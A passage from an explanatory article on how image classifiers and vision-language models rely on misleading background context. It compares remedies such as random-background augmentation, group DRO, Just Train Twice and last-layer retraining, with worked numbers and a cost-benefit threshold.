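| Qwen3.5, 2B and 27B | 44.0%, 58.9% | 37.8%, 62.7% | 6.2, −3.9 |

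The claim that larger models cope better with misleading contexts is right in the sense that the larger model was more accurate in every column. But the gap between accuracy with and without the cue hardly changed for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, and shrank only a little for InternVL3.5. For Llama, the ratio of errors with the cue to errors without it rose from 2.6 to 3.1. GPT-4o's gap was much smaller than GPT-4o mini's, though OpenAI has not published the size of either model. Qwen3.5's gap disappeared, but the larger model did better with the description than without it, so it may have used the description as a hint.

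These gaps don't measure reliance alone, because the ordinary questions in SpuriVerse are different questions and probably easier. A better comparison would use the artificial pictures without the cue, but Yang, Lee and colleagues used those to select questions and don't report the 15 models' scores on them. Models in the same family can differ in training as well as size.

The data suggest that size alone doesn't reliably make a model less dependent on context. The case for broader training data is stronger, because accuracy on UrbanCars rose with the amount of data about as consistently in the mismatched groups as in the matched ones. It is still unclear whether more data also narrows the gap between those groups. To find out, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on datasets of several sizes, then test each one on the same objects in usual and unusual surroundings.

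## Whether training can reduce the reliance without losing accuracy

Since larger models don't reliably depend less on context, many researchers have tried to reduce the dependence directly. Some change the training images, some give certain images more weight, and some retrain only the last layer of a trained network. On the standard tests, these methods greatly improve accuracy where the context is misleading, but they usually lower average accuracy by a few points. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the context misleads the model in use.

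### Random backgrounds and random distractors

The most direct method breaks the link between context and label in the training data:

1. Cut each object out of its photograph.
2. Paste it onto a background picked without regard to the label, and add other objects picked in the same way.
3. Keep the original label and train the network as usual.

Training with random backgrounds still minimizes the average loss. In the earlier regression with cows and camels, the first training step gave context a weight proportional to 0.95 − 0.05, the share of backgrounds that matched the label minus the share that did not. With random backgrounds, both shares are 0.5, so the weight is zero. Adding random backgrounds can raise accuracy for the right reason, because they carry no information about the label and a rule that relies on them makes errors in training.

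Robotics researchers use a broader version called *domain randomisation*. They hope that if simulated training scenes vary enough, the model will treat real scenes as further variations. Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, 2017). It could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, even when distractors were present or the objects were partly hidden.

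But random placement can also do harm. In *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018) pasted extra objects into a detector's training pictures. The detector improved when the objects were in suitable surroundings and got worse when they were in random ones. This is compatible with Tobin's result, because Tobin's detector had to work in a room that the simulator did not reproduce, while Dvornik and colleagues tested theirs on ordinary photographs, where the usual context still helped.

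Rare classes may need such methods most, because their few pictures often share the same surroundings. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a network trained on equal numbers of pictures per class with one trained on unequal numbers. The two networks' attribution maps were similar for common classes but much less so for rare ones. This could mean that the second network relied more on background for rare classes, or just that it had learned them badly. Their remedy adds a penalty that pulls the map for a rare class towards the maps for the common classes to which the network assigns the highest probabilities. It favours compact, connected maps, but a compact map can still lie on the background.

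### Minimising the worst group's loss

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, leaves the pictures alone and changes the objective. Sagawa and colleagues divide the training data into groups by label and context, then look for the parameters θ that minimise

max over groups g of [(1/n_g) × the sum of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over the pictures in g]

where n_g is the number of pictures in group g. For example, Waterbirds has 3,498 training pictures of landbirds on land and 56 of waterbirds on land. Suppose a change to the network would cut the average loss on the 56 from 1.0 to 0.5 but raise the loss on the 3,498 from 0.05 to 0.06. The first effect lowers the total loss by 28 and the second raises it by 35, so ordinary training would reject the change. Group DRO would accept it if waterbirds on land were the worst group.

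The formula is often not enough by itself, because a network that fits every training picture already has a maximum group loss near zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by stopping training early. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds | Celebrity hair colour |
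|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3%, 60.0% | 94.8%, 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7%, 21.3% | 95.8%, 37.8% |
| Group DRO | 97.4%, 76.9% | 94.7%, 41.1% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6%, 84.6% | 93.5%, 86.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2%, 86.0% | 91.8%, 88.3% |

With ordinary training, the strong penalty reduced accuracy on the rare groups, because a network that cannot fit every picture gets the best average result by fitting the common ones. Combining the same penalty with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 25 and 46 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by about 1 point.

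Models also generalise less well on small groups. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer chooses. This adds about eight times as much to the loss of the smallest group, which has 56 examples, as to that of the largest, which has 3,498, so training gives the small group more weight.

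### Training twice

Group DRO needs to know the context of every training picture. *Just Train Twice* tries to find the difficult pictures without that information:

1. Train an ordinary network for a limited time.
2. Collect the training pictures it gets wrong, called the error set E.
3. Train a second network to minimise λ × (total loss on E) + (total loss on the other pictures), where λ is greater than 1.

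The first network tends to learn the easy cue before anything else, so its errors include many of the exceptions to that cue. On Waterbirds, these errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. The method raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 86.7%, while group DRO reached 91.4%. Across four image and text tasks, it raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points.

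Only 19.1% of E consisted of waterbirds on land. E also included many waterbirds on water, where the background helps, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Some of the improvement therefore came from giving more weight to waterbirds, the less common label, rather than from breaking the link with the background.

The method also needs some pictures with known contexts to choose its settings, such as λ and the length of the first training run. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead gave a worst-group accuracy of only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on hair colour. About 119 labelled pictures were enough for Waterbirds, but with half as many, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%.

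In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested training without any group labels. On four of seven datasets, Just Train Twice had lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. On records of patients hospitalised with acute heart disease, its worst-group accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 93.3% for ordinary training. Just Train Twice trains a second network with more weight on the examples that the first got wrong. Those examples may be exceptions to a shortcut, but they may also be mislabelled or difficult.

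### Features that a network has learned but doesn't use

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether a network that relies on the background has failed to learn about the birds. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested them on ordinary composite images and on birds against plain grey.

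| Training pictures | Worst group, with backgrounds | Worst group, on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network misclassified most of the birds in its worst group when they were shown on a background, but could classify nearly all of them correctly without one. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a bird on a background is approximately the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, a waterbird might add 2 to the score for "waterbird" while a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network gives the wrong answer even though it has recognised the bird.

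If the features are good and only their weights are wrong, it should be enough to change the weights:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which adds up the features to produce an answer.
3. Collect a small held-out set in which every combination of label and context is equally common.
4. Fit a new last layer to that set by logistic regression.

The held-out set matters because the network has already fitted the training pictures, including the exceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training data for the last step worked significantly worse than using held-out data.

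These results mean that a network sometimes relies on a shortcut even though it has also learned the target features. This complicates the gradient starvation account, in which the easy cue slows the learning of the target. However, the Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may have learned a good deal about birds before training on the composites.

A second experiment used networks without that advantage. In each picture, the top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half showed something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on pictures where the halves conflicted. By training a new last layer on the networks' features, Kirichenko and colleagues could still tell coats from dresses with high accuracy. This worked less well for cars and trucks unless the training data included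 some pictures where the digit did not match the label, because a new last layer cannot use a feature that the network never learned.

Gourabathina and colleagues' method does not need a balanced set. It gives more weight to held-out examples that the network classifies wrongly or with low confidence, finds the few directions in which these examples' features vary most, and corrects the last layer only along those directions. Without any group labels, it reached 90.1% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 82.0% when the correction could use every direction. This method also depends on the network having already learned the features it needs.

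### Teaching an encoder to ignore backgrounds

Vision-language models such as CLIP turn each picture into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that the embedding of an object on a background is close to the sum of the object's embedding and the background's embedding. Across 300,000 composite pictures, the average similarity between the composite's embedding and this sum was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. For comparable encoders trained only on pictures, it was 0.66 to 0.75. These figures may overstate how separate the object and background are in the embedding, because if most of an encoder's embeddings point in roughly the same direction, the sum of any two will resemble a third.

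They use the near-additive structure as follows:

1. Paste an object onto K random backgrounds and average the embeddings. The object's part stays, while the backgrounds average out to something that is the same for every object. The variance of what remains shrinks in proportion to 1/K.
2. Train the encoder to place the same object on new backgrounds as close as possible to that average. The loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity.
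3. Freeze the encoder and train an ordinary linear classifier on its embeddings.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the background matched the bird in 95% or 100% of the classifier's training images. The middle row is a control in which the encoder was trained to classify the same composites with the usual cross-entropy loss.

| Encoder | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
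|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Random backgrounds, usual loss | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| Full method | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

Random backgrounds alone produced about 70 to 80% of the improvement. At 95%, retraining the last layer did almost as well as the full method, reaching 91.3% for CLIP and 92.2% for SigLIP 2. However, this retraining requires pictures with mismatched backgrounds.

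Zaazou and Thomas stress that their method works when the training data contain no mismatched pictures, but this is true only of the last step. In the second step, the encoder sees waterbirds on land, in composites made from the same two photograph collections as Waterbirds. The method's results on natural photographs are better evidence. There it improved worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points for two pairs of similar birds. In a test with cars and trucks, the method gained 30 points over the original CLIP encoder, although the encoder's extra training included no trucks.

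They also replaced the averages in the first step with two arbitrary targets, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. The worst group on Waterbirds still scored 90.2%, but the scores on the two pairs of birds in natural photographs were 11.7% and 7.1%. A high score on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will work elsewhere.

The full method also made CLIP much worse at recognising places. Its accuracy on pictures of classrooms fell from 93% to 0%, and on canyons from 92% to 1%. Accuracy on igloos fell less, from 93% to 81%. Zaazou and Thomas accept this loss as a consequence of ignoring backgrounds and advise against the method where the surroundings are an important signal.

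*LeVLJEPA* changes the original training instead. CLIP and SigLIP learn partly by telling a picture's own caption from other pictures' captions. LeVLJEPA's encoder learns only by predicting a caption's embedding from its picture's embedding, and the reverse. On ImageNet-9 objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 78.4% for SigLIP and 77.3% for CLIP's method. It was also the most accurate on same-class backgrounds, and switching to random backgrounds lowered its accuracy about as much as SigLIP's. It therefore seems slightly more accurate in general, but not clearly less reliant on context. It was less accurate than SigLIP at classifying ImageNet pictures from text descriptions alone (42.5% compared with 50.8%).

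### One cue replaces another

Most of these methods target a known cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the UrbanCars test, found that suppressing one cue can make a network rely more on another.

A small example shows how this can happen. A linear model must tell city cars from country cars, and training minimises its squared error. The car's shape indicates the right answer in 90% of pictures, the background in 95% and a second object in 95%, independently of one another within each class. Each cue counts as +1 if it suggests "city" and −1 if it suggests "country". The best weights are:

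| Training data | Shape | Background | Second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Backgrounds balanced | 0.32 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Both cues balanced | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

For a city car on a city street beside a cow, the original model outputs 0.20 + 0.42 − 0.42 = 0.20 and correctly answers "city", because the background (+0.42) cancels out the misleading cow (−0.42). After training on balanced backgrounds, the model no longer uses the background, so it outputs 0.32 − 0.67 = −0.35 and answers incorrectly.

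Gourabathina and colleagues proved a related result for group DRO. Any set of groups includes at least one whose omission means that either ordinary training already gives a best solution for the remaining groups, or some best solution for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does. The theorem doesn't imply that every omitted group does worse. When they labelled only one identity at a time in a dataset of abusive comments, group DRO still scored 63 to 67% on the worst of all the identity groups, compared with 48% for ordinary training.

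*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that benchmarks also disagree about which method is best. In figures that Gourabathina and colleagues collected, the methods AFR, CnC and GIC scored 90.4%, 88.5% and 86.3% on the worst Waterbirds group. On hair colour, the order was reversed, with scores of 82.0%, 88.8% and 89.4%. A developer should therefore choose a method by its results on data that resemble the intended use, rather than by its average over well-known benchmarks.

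### When the loss is worth bearing

Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy a₁ where the context helps and b₁ where it misleads, and a model with less reliance on context has accuracies a₂ and b₂. If the context misleads in a share q of pictures, the second model makes fewer errors when

q × (b₂ − b₁) > (1 − q) × (a₁ − a₂)

Going by the results in *Just Train Twice*, the ordinary Waterbirds network correctly classified 98.6% of birds on matching backgrounds and 73.1% of birds on mismatched ones. The network trained twice had a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%. If it scored that on both mismatched groups, its average implies about 93.6% on the matched ones, and it would make fewer errors than the ordinary network only if more than about 27% of the backgrounds were mismatched. The same calculation puts this threshold at about 21% for group DRO. The threshold is about 12% for Xiao and colleagues'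 network trained on random backgrounds, which lost 2.5 points where backgrounds helped and gained 18 where they did not.

Mismatched pictures make up 5% of the Waterbirds training data, well below these thresholds. If the frequencies are the same in use and all errors matter equally, ordinary training is the better choice. But if an error on a mismatched picture does ten times as much harm as one on a matched picture, the threshold for Just Train Twice falls from 27% to 3.5%. This could apply to a medical system whose errors fall mainly on an unusual group of patients.

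Reducing the reliance also makes sense when a model will be used in places where nobody knows the frequencies, or when its user already has the contextual information and wants independent evidence. It makes less sense when objects are often small or hidden and the surroundings won't change. Removing clutter lowered a robot's success on one of the tasks described earlier, and the fine-tuning on SpuriVerse that helped most with misleading cues lowered scores on ordinary questions by 14 points.

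Last-layer retraining leaves the background features in the network, so developers who expect conditions to change can also fit a new last layer for each setting. This is similar to the earlier proposal to relearn what an unstable cue indicates. They lose this option if the encoder can no longer recognise a background such as a classroom.
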